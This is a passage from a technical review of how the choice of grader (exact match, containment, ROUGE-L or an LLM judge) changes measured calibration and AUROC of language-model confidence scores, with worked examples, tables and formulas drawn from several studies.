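On multiple choice, P(True) was mostly underconfident, at least for the three larger models. Qwen2.5 32B got only about 18% of the questions wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most about 0.18 of its ECE of 0.440, and the rest must come from underconfidence. When accuracy falls on the open version, it moves closer to these low confidence scores, so P(True)'s ECE would improve whether the fall came from harder questions or a strict judge.

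For CCPS, the differences between formats are only 0.004 to 0.024, equivalent to 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points of accuracy, which is less than GPT-4's average error in Kapoor and colleagues' comparison. The CCPS classifier for open answers also learned from labels that GPT-4o-mini had produced. If the judge rejects some correct answers in the training data, the classifier can learn to expect those rejections. The invented model in the worked example has a true accuracy of 0.70 but an accuracy of 0.645 according to the judge. A classifier trained on the judge's labels might give every answer a confidence of 0.645. Its measured ECE would then be zero, although its confidence would be 0.055 too low. A low ECE on MMLU-OE therefore means that CCPS predicts GPT-4o-mini's verdicts well, but whether it predicts correctness equally well depends on how accurate those verdicts are.

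### When the better confidence signal depends on the format

Grading could also affect which of two confidence signals looks better. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CritiCal*, asked five models for two self-reports, one of confidence in the specific answer and one of uncertainty about the question as a whole. The uncertainty reports had lower ECE on open questions, while the confidence reports had lower ECE and higher AUROC on multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that a short list of options lets a model eliminate alternatives and judge its choice precisely, while uncertainty better captures the ambiguity of an open question.

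Zong and colleagues specify exact match for open questions and give no rule for multiple choice, where they probably matched letters. They did not use an LLM judge to mark answers, so their design is closer to using exact match everywhere, the approach that produced the largest false difference in the worked example.

Strict marking of the open answers could change which of the two signals looks better calibrated. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.70, its average confidence is 0.72, and its uncertainty reports imply an average of 0.60. Confidence is closer to the true accuracy. But if exact match marks a fifth of the correct answers wrong, measured accuracy falls to 0.56, and the uncertainty reports look better.

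That reversal cannot happen when both signals are far above the true accuracy, because changing the grader then moves both ECE values by about the same amount. The results on MATH-Perturb, a set of altered competition problems with open answers, fit this case. GPT-4o's accuracy was between 42% and 45%, and its ECE was 0.521 for uncertainty and 0.526 for confidence, which is possible only if both signals were much too high. A more lenient grader would probably have left the order of the two ECE values unchanged. They differ by only 0.005, though, and the differences for the two other models with published figures on this benchmark were 0.007 and 0.022.

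Exact match was more likely to misgrade answers on the open factual benchmarks, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where a correct name or phrase can take several forms. Regrading those answers with an LLM judge would show whether uncertainty still has an advantage. The multiple-choice half of the finding has exceptions that grading is unlikely to explain. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o's ECE was lower for uncertainty (0.079) than for confidence (0.103).

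### The case for mixed grading

The main argument for mixed grading is accuracy. A string rule rarely misgrades a single letter, but a judge is much more accurate on open answers. In Kapoor and colleagues' comparison, the average error was 8.7 or 4.5 points with a judge and 16.8 with substring matching. As in the worked example, using one judge for everything would not change the errors on open answers.

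Cost is another argument for string matching, but a weaker one than it used to be. In the reasoning benchmark, Khanmohammadi and colleagues spent about $746 on all their automated labelling, which included judging individual reasoning steps even in the multiple-choice datasets. Since the judge's prompt also asks for a final grade, they may already have its verdicts on many answers they graded by string matching. Comparing the two would show how often the two methods give different grades on multiple choice, but would reveal little about the judge's errors on open answers.

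Mixed grading also has little effect on these studies' main comparisons, between confidence methods on the same dataset. On MMLU-OE with Mistral Small 24B, CCPS had an ECE of 0.068, and Kapoor and colleagues' fine-tuning method had 0.108. Both methods were trained on labels from the same judge and evaluated on the same answers and labels, so the switch of grader between formats cannot have produced that difference. The comparison with P(True) is a little less even, because P(True) was not trained on the judge's labels and so could not adapt to how the judge grades.

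Some comparisons between datasets also avoid the problem of mixed grading. In the reasoning benchmark, nearly all methods had very poor calibration on the medical questions of MedMCQA and did better on MMLU-Pro. Both datasets are multiple-choice and were graded by the same rule. Accuracy on MedMCQA hardly rose with confidence, which could be due to poor confidence estimates or errors in the answer key, but not to a change of grader. The grader does change between MMLU-Pro and MATH, because MATH has open answers.

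Researchers outside the study of confidence now also mix graders, often with more safeguards. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tests models on 321 items from six Japanese financial certification exams. For the 193 multiple-choice items, a text pattern extracts the chosen option, and an LLM judge takes over if the output is malformed. A judge also decides whether short answers are equivalent to the reference. Answer forms earn credit for each correctly filled blank, and essays for each key point they cover.

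These rules suit the items, but they make scores on different exams hard to compare. Claude Fable 5 scored 97.1% on the accountancy exam, which is all multiple-choice, and 79.4% on the tax exam, which consists of forms and essays. The tax exam may be harder, or partial credit and essay grading may be stricter than letter matching.

GPT-5.1 was the judge throughout. Sugiura and colleagues regraded the answers with a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, and obtained closely matching scores. This checks the grading more directly than citing an agreement figure for an older model, because it uses the study's own answers. It can reveal errors that only one judge makes, but not errors that both make, such as rejecting a valid answer missing from the answer key.

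## The same answers graded by a stricter string rule

Zong and colleagues' results left open whether strict marking had determined which confidence signal looked better calibrated. Kim and Kang measured an effect of this kind by grading one set of answers twice, with a lenient string rule and a strict one, and comparing verbalized confidence with token confidence under each. Both signals were evaluated on the same answers and labels in each comparison, so neither could benefit from a difference in grading. The strictness of the shared rule still affected which signal performed better.

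### How the regrading worked

The study covers five open models and four datasets: TriviaQA, school-science questions from SciQ, four subjects from MMLU, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Each model gave a guess and a probability. The researchers measured token confidence for the guess twice, once after the question alone and once in the confidence prompt that had produced the guess.

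The main grading rule marks a guess correct if it contains the reference answer or is contained in it. TriviaQA supplies a list of aliases for each answer. SciQ and MMLU are multiple-choice datasets, but in the main experiment the models did not see the options, and the rule compared each guess with the text of the correct option.

Kim and Kang regraded the same answers by exact match instead of containment, leaving the confidence scores unchanged. They did this for every dataset except TruthfulQA, giving 15 settings, each pairing one model with one dataset. Average accuracy fell from 0.493 to 0.387, so exact match rejected more than a fifth of the answers that containment had accepted.

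The table shows how much the regrading changed the gap between the two signals (the score of verbalized confidence minus that of token confidence).

| Where token confidence is read | Shift in ECE gap | Shift in AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|
| After a bare question | 0.181 | 0.033 |
| In the prompt that produced the answer | 0.005 | 0.027 |

The same change in labels shifted the ECE gap 36 times as much in one row as in the other, because of where each score lies relative to accuracy.

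### Which side of accuracy a score lies on

A stricter rule lowers measured accuracy, which moves it closer to confidence scores below it and further from those above it. The number line below marks the averages.

```
0        T             E      C             P       V       1
|--------+-------------+------+-------------+-------+-------|
       0.149         0.387  0.493         0.732   0.86
```

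C is accuracy under containment and E is accuracy under exact match. T is token confidence after a bare question, P is token confidence in the confidence prompt, and V is verbalized confidence. V is estimated from an earlier version of the paper, in which three models' stated confidence averaged 0.908 when they were right and 0.807 when they were wrong. T and P come from the study's main results, so the distances are approximate.

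| Signal | Distance from accuracy, containment | Distance from accuracy, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, bare question | 0.344 below | 0.238 below |
| Token confidence, confidence prompt | 0.239 above | 0.345 above |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.37 above | 0.47 above |

If a score is above accuracy in every confidence group, or below it in every group, its ECE is its average distance from accuracy. A 0.106 fall in accuracy therefore raises the ECE of a score above accuracy by 0.106 and lowers the ECE of a score below it by the same amount. Verbalized confidence is above accuracy and the bare-question token score is below it, so the gap between their ECEs should change by 0.212. The prompted token score is also above accuracy, so the gap between its ECE and that of verbalized confidence should not change.

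The measured shifts of 0.181 and 0.005 are close to those predictions. The first is a little smaller than predicted, probably because real scores vary from answer to answer. Some answers have high token confidence even after a bare question, and among those answers strict grading makes the token score look worse.

If a grader rejected every answer, a model that always reported zero confidence would have a perfect ECE. Feng and colleagues describe a similar effect on the Brier score, where each correct answer that exact match marks wrong favours whichever confidence rule gave it the lower value.

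The grading still affected the results for the prompted token score, even though the shift there is small. On the number line, both signals look about 0.106 more overconfident under exact match. These increases cancel when one ECE is subtracted from the other, so reporting only the difference would hide them.

The shift can reverse a ranking, depending on how close the two signals were beforehand. Token confidence averages 0.149 and verbalized confidence averages 0.86, so verbalized confidence is closer to accuracy only when accuracy is above the halfway point of about 0.505. In three comparisons on SciQ, the stricter rule reversed which signal had the lower ECE.

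Results from the earlier version of the paper suggest why the ranking on SciQ was vulnerable to a change in grading. When the prompt contained only the question, verbalized confidence had a lower ECE than token confidence on SciQ for two of the three models, but by only 0.055 for Llama 3 8B. On MMLU, its ECE was already 0.365 to 0.500 higher for all three models, so a shift in favor of token confidence could only widen the gap.

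### Why AUROC moved less

The number-line argument does not apply to AUROC, which changes only because the stricter rule marks some answers wrong that the looser rule marked correct.

Suppose exact match had rejected a random sample of the answers containment accepted. Those answers would make up 0.106/0.613, or about 17%, of the answers marked wrong. Their confidence scores would be distributed like those of the answers still marked correct, so every AUROC would move 17% of the way towards 0.5, and the gap between two signals would shrink by the same proportion. In the earlier version, the AUROC gap after a bare question was 0.094 under containment. Random rejections would reduce it by about 0.016, roughly half the size of the shifts Kim and Kang measured.

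The rest may reflect a link between an answer's wording and its confidence. A string rule rejects answers because of their wording, so if confidence also depends on wording, the grader's errors will correlate with the confidence scores, which Santilli and colleagues identified as the damaging kind of error.

Kim and Kang tested for such a link by placing different correct answers in the prompt and asking the model for a probability. On TriviaQA, replacing the first listed alias with the dataset's standard answer raised verbalized confidence by 0.072 on average. But when they compared a model's own accepted answer with a differently worded standard answer, the average difference was only 0.002. So wording can affect verbalized confidence, but the second result gives little reason to expect a large distortion for answers that models write themselves.

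The study's main finding, that the text before an answer can change which signal performs better, also held under the stricter rule, but in fewer settings. In the earlier version, which regraded all four datasets, changing that text reversed which signal had the better ECE in 4 of 12 settings under containment and in 2 under exact match. For AUROC, the counts were 9 and 7.

### Why TruthfulQA was left out

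On TruthfulQA, the models' accuracies under exact match ranged from 0.023 to 0.048, so about 20 to 40 of each model's 817 answers were marked correct. The reference answers are mostly full sentences, while the prompt asks for a short guess. If the reference is "Nothing happens to you" and the model writes "No effect", the two strings have no word in common.

Labels like these make calibration figures almost meaningless. A model that reported zero confidence in every answer would have an ECE of 0.023 to 0.048, better than most of the trained confidence methods in the previous section. A model that stated 0.86 confidence would look overconfident by more than 0.8, however many of its answers were true. AUROC would also be very imprecise. With 20 of 817 answers graded correct, a common approximation gives an AUROC of 0.6 a standard error of about 0.07, twice the size of the shifts in the other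 datasets.

Leaving the dataset out was therefore reasonable, and it also clearly shows that one string rule does not suit every dataset. Exact match is usable on TriviaQA, where a list of aliases covers many of the ways to write a name. On TruthfulQA, with the same clean-up and code, it measures little more than whether the model happened to reproduce a sentence. A study that graded all four datasets by exact match would be grading uniformly, but it would report a collapse in calibration on TruthfulQA that came largely from the rule.

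Containment avoids the near-zero accuracy but can accept wrong guesses when references are long. It accepts any guess that appears inside a reference, so the one-word guess "seeds" would pass against "The seeds pass through your digestive system", whatever the model meant. Longer references contain more short guesses, so Kim and Kang's rule probably has a higher false acceptance rate on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA, although nobody has measured either.

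### The same questions with the options restored

SciQ and MMLU can also be graded without comparing wording. In a separate experiment, Kim and Kang showed the models all four options, asked for one letter and a confidence, and marked the letter against the answer key. They used the probability of that letter as the token confidence. In the earlier version of the paper, three models gave a readable letter and confidence for 99.8% of the questions, or 6,453 in all.

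The table compares the AUROC gap in this experiment with the average for the same models and datasets when the models wrote their answers as text. A positive gap favours verbalized confidence. The rows differ in the label just before the answer, which is "Answer:" after a plain question and "Guess:" in the confidence prompt.

| Label before the answer | Text answers, containment | Option letters, letter matching |
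|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" | +0.10 | −0.21 |
| "Guess:" | −0.07 | −0.16 |

With text answers, the better signal depended on the label. With option letters, token confidence ranked answers better under both labels, and the signal with the higher AUROC stayed the same in all six settings when the label changed. ECE remained less stable, with the better signal changing in two of the six.

Restoring the options also changes the task, as in the two versions of MMLU that Khanmohammadi and colleagues used, so this difference should not be attributed to more accurate grading.

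The meaning of token confidence also changed. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the probability of a text answer is divided among its many possible phrasings. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on when models should decline to answer, notes that uncertainty in multiple choice concerns a single choice among the options rather than a whole sequence of tokens. This difference alone could make token confidence a better guide to correctness.

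Making the string rule stricter moved the AUROC gap by about 0.03, while moving from text to letters changed it by about 0.31 after "Answer:" and 0.09 after "Guess:". The change of task probably explains most of the 0.31 change. The regrading gives only a rough idea of how much the marking could contribute, because the difference between two string rules may not resemble the difference between either rule and the truth.

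### How far the two string rules are from the truth

Kim and Kang have no human labels for the regraded answers, so 0.387 and 0.493 are accuracies under two grading rules. The true accuracy could lie between them or outside them. Containment is not necessarily correct just because exact match is stricter by construction.

The closest thing to a human check is in their experiment with supplied answers, where they showed other models thousands of answers that the string rule had marked wrong. They used looser text matching to find answers close to a reference and reviewed those by hand. They removed 38 of the 7,229 cases because the answers were correct and kept eight as confirmed errors, so the string rule had wrongly rejected most of the answers they reviewed. Because the review covered only answers that resembled a reference, it cannot establish the overall rate of false rejections.

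Human grading of other models' answers suggests how large the errors can be. In *Judging the Judges*, Mistral 7B Instruct answered 400 TriviaQA questions. Exact match marked 20.25% of its answers correct, a containment rule marked 44.00% correct, and people marked 60.75% correct. Even the more lenient containment rule must have rejected more than a quarter of the correct answers. If the model had stated an average confidence of 0.86, it would have looked overconfident by 0.66, 0.42 or 0.25, depending on the grader.

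Llama 2 13B's chat version fared worse. Exact match accepted one of its 400 answers, while people accepted 226.

Those figures do not apply directly to Kim and Kang's models. The containment rule in *Judging the Judges* accepts an answer only when a reference appears inside it, so it would reject some short answers that Kim and Kang's rule accepts. Long-winded answers should also be rarer in Kim and Kang's data, because 98.1% of the outputs they analysed in the earlier version followed the requested two-line format with no commentary. Still, the human labels show that replacing a strict string rule with a lenient one may remove only part of the grading error.

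An LLM judge would label some answers differently from either string rule. It could accept "No effect" for "Nothing happens to you" and reject "York" for "New York City", so measured accuracy might be higher or lower than under containment. Once the new accuracy is known, the direction in which ECE moves would still follow from the number-line argument.

Another limit is that most of the models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters and are far weaker than today's leading systems. For a very accurate model, both confidence signals may lie below the true accuracy. Strict grading could then make the lower signal look better calibrated when it is actually worse, a reversal like the one in the invented example about Zong and colleagues' two signals.

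## Word overlap against an LLM judge on three question-answering datasets

Kim and Kang compared two string rules, so their results don't show what happens when an LLM judge replaces string matching. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) graded the same answers to factual questions from three datasets twice, once by word overlap and once with an LLM judge. Both gradings were uniform, but which dataset had the more informative confidence scores sometimes depended on the grading method.

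### One set of answers, two uniform graders

The datasets were NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA, and SQuAD (longer and more complex questions). Each supplied between 3,610 and 4,150 questions. Two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, were told to answer as briefly as possible. The word-overlap grader used ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3. The judge, GPT-4o mini, was given the reference answer and classified each response as correct, incorrect or a refusal, with refusals counted as wrong.

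The two graders gave very different accuracies:

| Dataset | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 24.2% | 43.2% | 7.8% | 39.0% |
| SQuAD | 20.2% | 25.0% | 5.8% | 25.3% |
| TriviaQA | 58.8% | 71.1% | 29.0% | 64.8% |

If Llama's average stated confidence were the same on NQ-Open and SQuAD, its overconfidence would be 18.2 percentage points higher on SQuAD when graded by the LLM judge, but only 4.0 points higher when graded by ROUGE-L.

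Janiak and colleagues measured AUROC for several confidence scores. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric-mean token confidence from the "NYC" example, so it ranks answers the same way. Semantic entropy measures how widely ten sampled answers to each question spread over different meanings. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal activations vary across the sampled answers. eRank, which the researchers adapted for this purpose, measures how many independent directions the activations occupy.

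The table shows Llama's AUROC on two of the datasets. A positive difference means the score separated right from wrong answers better on NQ-Open.

| Confidence score | NQ-Open, ROUGE-L | TriviaQA, ROUGE-L | Difference | NQ-Open, judge | TriviaQA, judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.733 | −0.024 | 0.700 | 0.789 | −0.089 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.769 | +0.009 | 0.742 | 0.832 | −0.090 |
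| Eigenscore | 0.816 | 0.752 | +0.064 | 0.686 | 0.734 | −0.048 |
| eRank | 0.825 | 0.717 | +0.108 | 0.632 | 0.660 | −0.028 |

Three of the four differences change sign. The +0.009 for semantic entropy is within sampling error, which is roughly 0.01 for each AUROC, but the differences for Eigenscore and eRank were larger before they reversed. When the judge replaced ROUGE-L, Llama's AUROCs for perplexity and semantic entropy fell slightly on NQ-Open and SQuAD but rose by about 0.06 on TriviaQA.

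The largest changes were for Mistral. Switching from ROUGE-L to the LLM judge lowered the AUROC of its perplexity from 0.852 to 0.584 on NQ-Open, from 0.516 to 0.500 on SQuAD and from 0.843 to 0.627 on TriviaQA. The difference between NQ-Open and SQuAD shrank from 0.336 to 0.084, so at face value three-quarters of it came from the grader.

However, the 0.516 is doubtful. Another table in the paper, from an experiment on repeated text, has starting values of 0.852 on NQ-Open, 0.842 on SQuAD and 0.843 on TriviaQA. The NQ-Open and TriviaQA values equal perplexity's scores, so 0.842 may be the right figure for SQuAD. In that case, the difference between NQ-Open and SQuAD was only 0.010 under ROUGE-L and larger under the judge. None of the 216 AUROC values in the full results is below 0.5, although several are barely above it. The researchers may have reversed any score that ranked answers the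 wrong way round, which would make comparisons between values near 0.5 unreliable. The Llama results in the table are safer evidence because they are well above 0.5.

The paper's headline figure, a performance drop of up to 45.9%, comes from Mistral on NQ-Open, where perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 with ROUGE grading to 0.584 with the LLM judge. The researchers divided the difference of 0.268 by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score, as is usual for a drop, gives 31%. Neither percentage accounts for chance, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity's advantage over chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

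### How often each grader was wrong

The judge's results deserve more trust only if its verdicts are more accurate. Janiak and colleagues had three people label 200 of Mistral's answers on NQ-Open, deliberately including many on which the two graders disagreed. One passage in the paper describes ROUGE as having high precision but missing many wrong answers, which contradicts the paper's table. The table gives ROUGE a precision of 0.401 and a recall of 0.957, so it rejected nearly all the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers it rejected were wrong. The abstract and the low accuracies under ROUGE-L are consistent with the table.

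The published precision, recall and agreement figures all fit the following counts:

| Grader | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 100 of 130 (77%) | 3 of 70 (4%) |
| LLM judge | 24 of 130 (18%) | 3 of 70 (4%) |

The judge was clearly better on this sample, but it still rejected almost a fifth of the correct answers, close to the 19.8% that Feng and colleagues measured for a different judge. Because the researchers selected for conflicts, these rates do not describe NQ-Open as a whole. The judge accepted between 34% and 42% of the answers that ROUGE-L rejected in the full dataset, while people accepted 60% of those it rejected in the sample. The judge's false rejections may explain part of that gap, but the selection probably made ROUGE-L look worse than it is.

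ROUGE-L also does better when answers are short. For *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), one of the researchers compared pairs of answers without seeing the graders' scores. ROUGE-L and an LLM judge both appeared adequate for short answers, but long answers were much harder to grade. The comparison covered 50 pairs per dataset, and the researchers treat it only as a sanity check.

Janiak and colleagues found something similar when they put five examples of short answers in the prompt. Llama's accuracy on NQ-Open was then 28.1% under ROUGE-L and 29.2% under the judge, and perplexity's average AUROC was almost the same under both. Mistral's accuracy still differed widely, at 20.9% under ROUGE-L and 35.8% under the judge.

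### What random marking errors do to AUROC

A grader that makes more mistakes might be expected to make every confidence score look worse. Santilli and colleagues derived the exact effect for errors that are unrelated to confidence. Let *u* be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and *v* the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. AUROC compares a random answer marked correct with a random answer marked wrong, and there are three cases:

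- Both labels are right, with probability *uv*. The first answer has the higher confidence as often as the true AUROC implies.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability (1 − *u*)(1 − *v*). The pair is the wrong way round, so the rate is one minus the true AUROC.
- One label is wrong. The two answers are then both correct or both wrong in reality, and the first has the higher confidence half the time.

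Adding up the cases and simplifying gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{obs}} = 0.5 + (u+v-1)\,(\mathrm{AUROC}-0.5)$$

The AUROC of every confidence score on a dataset moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the scores keep their order, apart from sampling noise, as long as *u* + *v* is greater than 1. Santilli and colleagues call AUROC "noisy but unbiased" under random errors in their main text, but their appendix describes it as biased towards 0.5, which the formula supports.

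Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a simpler formula. If the grader reverses each label at random with probability *p*, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{obs}} = \mathrm{AUROC}\,(1-2p)+p$$

This is the special case in which *u* and *v* both equal 1 − *p*. Reversing labels at random gives that result only if the dataset has equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues state this assumption in an appendix but not beside the formula in the main text, so a reader could easily apply the formula to any dataset.

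The condition matters a lot. In the table, the true AUROC is always 0.8 and the error probability is always 0.1. Only the share of answers that are really correct changes.

| Share really correct | *u* | *v* | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, the grader rejects 90 correct answers and 90 wrong ones. Half of the answers marked wrong are therefore correct, and no confidence score can separate them from the other correct answers. A study that compared this dataset with a balanced one would find a difference of 0.09 in AUROC, even though the true AUROC, the grader and its error rates are the same for both. Equal error rates therefore don't make AUROC comparable between datasets, just as the worked example showed for calibration.

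Real judges err mostly by rejecting correct answers, so easy datasets are affected most. Suppose a strong model is right 95% of the time, and a judge rejects 5% of its correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. About half of the answers marked wrong are then correct, and a true AUROC of 0.8 is measured as 0.65.

For Mistral on NQ-Open, all six methods that Janiak and colleagues compared had a higher AUROC under ROUGE-L than under the more accurate LLM judge. eRank, for instance, scored 0.925 under ROUGE-L and 0.678 under the judge. Random errors cannot explain these differences, because if ROUGE-L's extra mistakes had been random, they would have lowered each method's AUROC.

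Llama's answers on TriviaQA come closer to the random pattern. Perplexity and semantic entropy each had about 81% as much advantage over chance under ROUGE-L as under the judge, which fits the formula's prediction of equal proportions. But eRank's advantage was 36% larger under ROUGE-L. The most likely explanation is that ROUGE-L's mistakes are related to some confidence scores and not to others.

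### How answer length links graders and confidence scores

One such relation involves the length of the answer. If a correct answer of *n* words contains all *m* words of the reference in order, its ROUGE-L score is 2*m*/(*m* + *n*). With a one-word reference and a cut-off of 0.3, the grader rejects any answer longer than five words. Janiak and colleagues found that the most common error was rejecting correct but wordy answers. In their example, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" fails against the reference "1813" because it scores only 2/13, or 0.15. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

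Many confidence scores also depend on length. Without the length adjustment used in the "NYC" example, an answer's probability falls with each token. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.77 and a twenty-token answer 0.36, even if the model is equally likely to be right in both cases.

When the grader and the confidence score both penalise long answers, the score can appear to predict correctness even if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives 500 short answers and 500 long ones, and 300 of each are correct. A score that is high for short answers and low for long ones has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the grader rejects half of the correct long answers, the measured AUROC rises to 0.65. On a dataset where all the answers are short, the same score and grader would give 0.5. A reader could conclude that the model's confidence is more reliable on the first dataset,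 when the only difference is that its answers there vary more in length.

Janiak and colleagues used the length of Mistral's answers to predict errors. Under ROUGE-L, length had an AUROC of 0.934 on NQ-Open, 0.860 on SQuAD and 0.929 on TriviaQA, and it outperformed all six established or newly adapted methods on every dataset. Under the LLM judge, the figures fell to 0.634, 0.624 and 0.673. They stayed above chance because wrong answers tended to be longer, so a grader need not remove the link between length and correctness entirely.

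Eigenscore and eRank, which lost much of their apparent value under the judge, correlated strongly with length in both models (between 0.76 and 0.89). The researchers say that ROUGE had made eRank look promising, and treat this as an example of how a poor grader can mislead the development of new methods. But a strong correlation with length does not always mean that a method will score much lower under the judge. Llama's perplexity had a correlation of 0.84 with length, and its average AUROC barely changed, from 0.715 under ROUGE-L to 0.725 under the judge.

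Santilli and colleagues ran a broader study, covering seven graders, four datasets, four models and eight confidence methods. The models had to answer in one brief but complete sentence, a format that fits poorly with short reference answers. Simple length baselines competed well with the confidence methods when the grader measured word overlap or compared numerical representations of meaning, but they came last when the grader was an LLM judge.

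To check which graders were reliable, the researchers collected four human labels for each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5 7B, 150 each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. LLM judges agreed most closely with the human labels. ROUGE-L's agreement depended heavily on its cut-off, and the best cut-off differed between datasets.

A version of ROUGE-L that measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer avoids the length problem. When a complete match was required, its scores matched human judgments better than those of any other method except the judges. Like containment, though, it accepts an answer that lists several wrong candidates along with the right one. Santilli and colleagues suggest that unusual words could both lower a model's confidence and reduce the overlap with the reference, so even a grader that is fair to long answers may make errors that track confidence.

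### Choosing a grader that favours a method

If the ranking of methods depends on the grader, researchers can improve a method's apparent rank by choosing the grader. To measure by how much, Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each of 14 methods ranked in the top three across their question-answering experiments, first with an average over several LLM judges and then with whichever grader and settings favoured that method most.

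| Method | Share of top-three places, average of judges | Share of top-three places, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| TokenSAR, which weights tokens by relevance | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Thirteen of the 14 methods gained, though some gain is inevitable when each method gets the best of several gradings. The experiment shows that a top-three place means little if the researchers could choose the grader freely, although it is not evidence that anyone has chosen a grader to make a method look better. An advantage of uniform grading is that fixing one grader in advance for all datasets would remove that choice, but the grader might still favour one method by accident.

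Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used code for ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words, returns zero if the answer or the reference has only one word. BLEU, another overlap measure, returns zero for anything shorter than four words. Most reference answers in their datasets have one or two words, so these measures give many perfect answers a score of zero, most often on the datasets with the shortest references.

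### What averaging over judges can fix

Santilli and colleagues and Janiak and colleagues recommend LLM judges over word overlap, and the human labels support this recommendation. But a judge's verdicts can change with the model, the prompt or a repeated run. In experiments by Ielanskyi and colleagues, a method's AUROC varied across judges with a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which is as large as many of the differences between methods that papers report.

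One proposal is to compute AUROC separately with each judge and average the results. The judges tested came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families, with two prompts and different amounts of randomness. Averaging over four judges cut the standard deviation by about half, and using more than ten brought little further benefit. Grading the whole set of experiments with multiple judges cost only about $40, because each verdict is a few tokens long.

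The researchers estimated the halving by drawing results at random, with replacement, from a pool of 14 judge runs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the standard deviation of an average of four independent draws is always half that of one draw. It shows that an average depends less on which judges a researcher happens to pick, but not that it is more accurate.

Averaging AUROC values also does not remove the bias towards 0.5. Suppose three judges each reverse 10% of labels at random on a balanced dataset where the true AUROC is 0.8. The measured AUROC is 0.74 with each judge, so the average is also 0.74. If the judges erred independently, a majority vote on each answer would reduce the error rate to 2.8%, because at least two judges would have to be wrong about the same answer. The measured AUROC would then rise to 0.78.

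Independence is doubtful in practice. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that two judges gave the same correctness score to 93 of 100 answers and the same label to 98. In a separate check of 100 answers, people disagreed with the judge on fewer than 6%, so the judges may share some errors.

Disagreement between judges can also help people find bad reference answers and correct or remove them before grading. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. One question asks what kind of animal kodkods, margays and caracals are, and its reference answer is "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged copy of "wild cat". Another asks for the actor who played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*, and its aliases for "Sutherland"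 include several names for the Scottish county.

### Errors that track confidence under a judge

A judge's overall agreement with people does not show whether its errors are related to the confidence scores. Ilia and Aziz (2026) studied this in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, using human labels for 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous. They compared seven confidence methods on four models' answers, under the human labels and under a range of automatic graders.

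The methods with the highest AUROC under the human labels usually lost the most. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of Llama 3.1 8B's verbalized confidence was 0.92 with human labels and fell by 0.11 on average under the more accurate graders, while the worst method fell by 0.07 from 0.69. Random grading errors would produce much the same pattern, because they shrink every AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the same proportion. If they lowered 0.92 to 0.81, they would lower 0.69 to 0.64. The best method would also probably lose some of its AUROC because the researchers picked it using the human labels, and part of its lead on 100 answers may be luck.

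Random errors alone cannot explain other results. On the ambiguous questions, the same model's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.79 with human labels, but this fell by 0.37, to below chance, with the least accurate graders. With those graders, the worst method's AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.62. Random errors would have moved both scores in the same direction, so these graders must have made mistakes related to confidence.

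Ilia and Aziz also found that graders with similar accuracy could produce quite different rankings of the confidence methods, even when they agreed closely with people. They recommend checking a judge in the evaluation where it will be used, by computing AUROC on the same answers with human labels and with the judge's labels. In their experiments, about 100 human labels per dataset and model were enough to tell good graders from bad ones. Of the 67 papers on confidence in generated text that they surveyed, 61 used automatic grading, and only 14 of those made even the simpler check of comparing the grader with people.

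Using one model both to judge the answers and to supply the confidence score creates a particular risk. If the model has learned something false, it may give a wrong answer with high confidence and later mark that answer correct. As in the toy set, this can raise AUROC. Santilli and colleagues warn that such shared errors could inflate a method's measured performance, but they expect the effect to be limited because judges err fairly rarely.

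Ilia and Aziz's data contain weak evidence of the problem. They used Llama 3.1 8B both as one of the models under test and as a judge. When it judged its own TriviaQA answers, the wrong ones it accepted tended to have high token confidence. The sample is too small to establish the cause, but using a different judge is an easy precaution.

### Whether confident wording sways a judge

Verbalized confidence could also be linked to the judge's errors. If a model writes "I think it may be Paris" when it is unsure and "It is Paris" when it is sure, a judge that favours assertive wording will reject more of the hesitant answers. Its errors would make verbalized confidence look more informative than it is.

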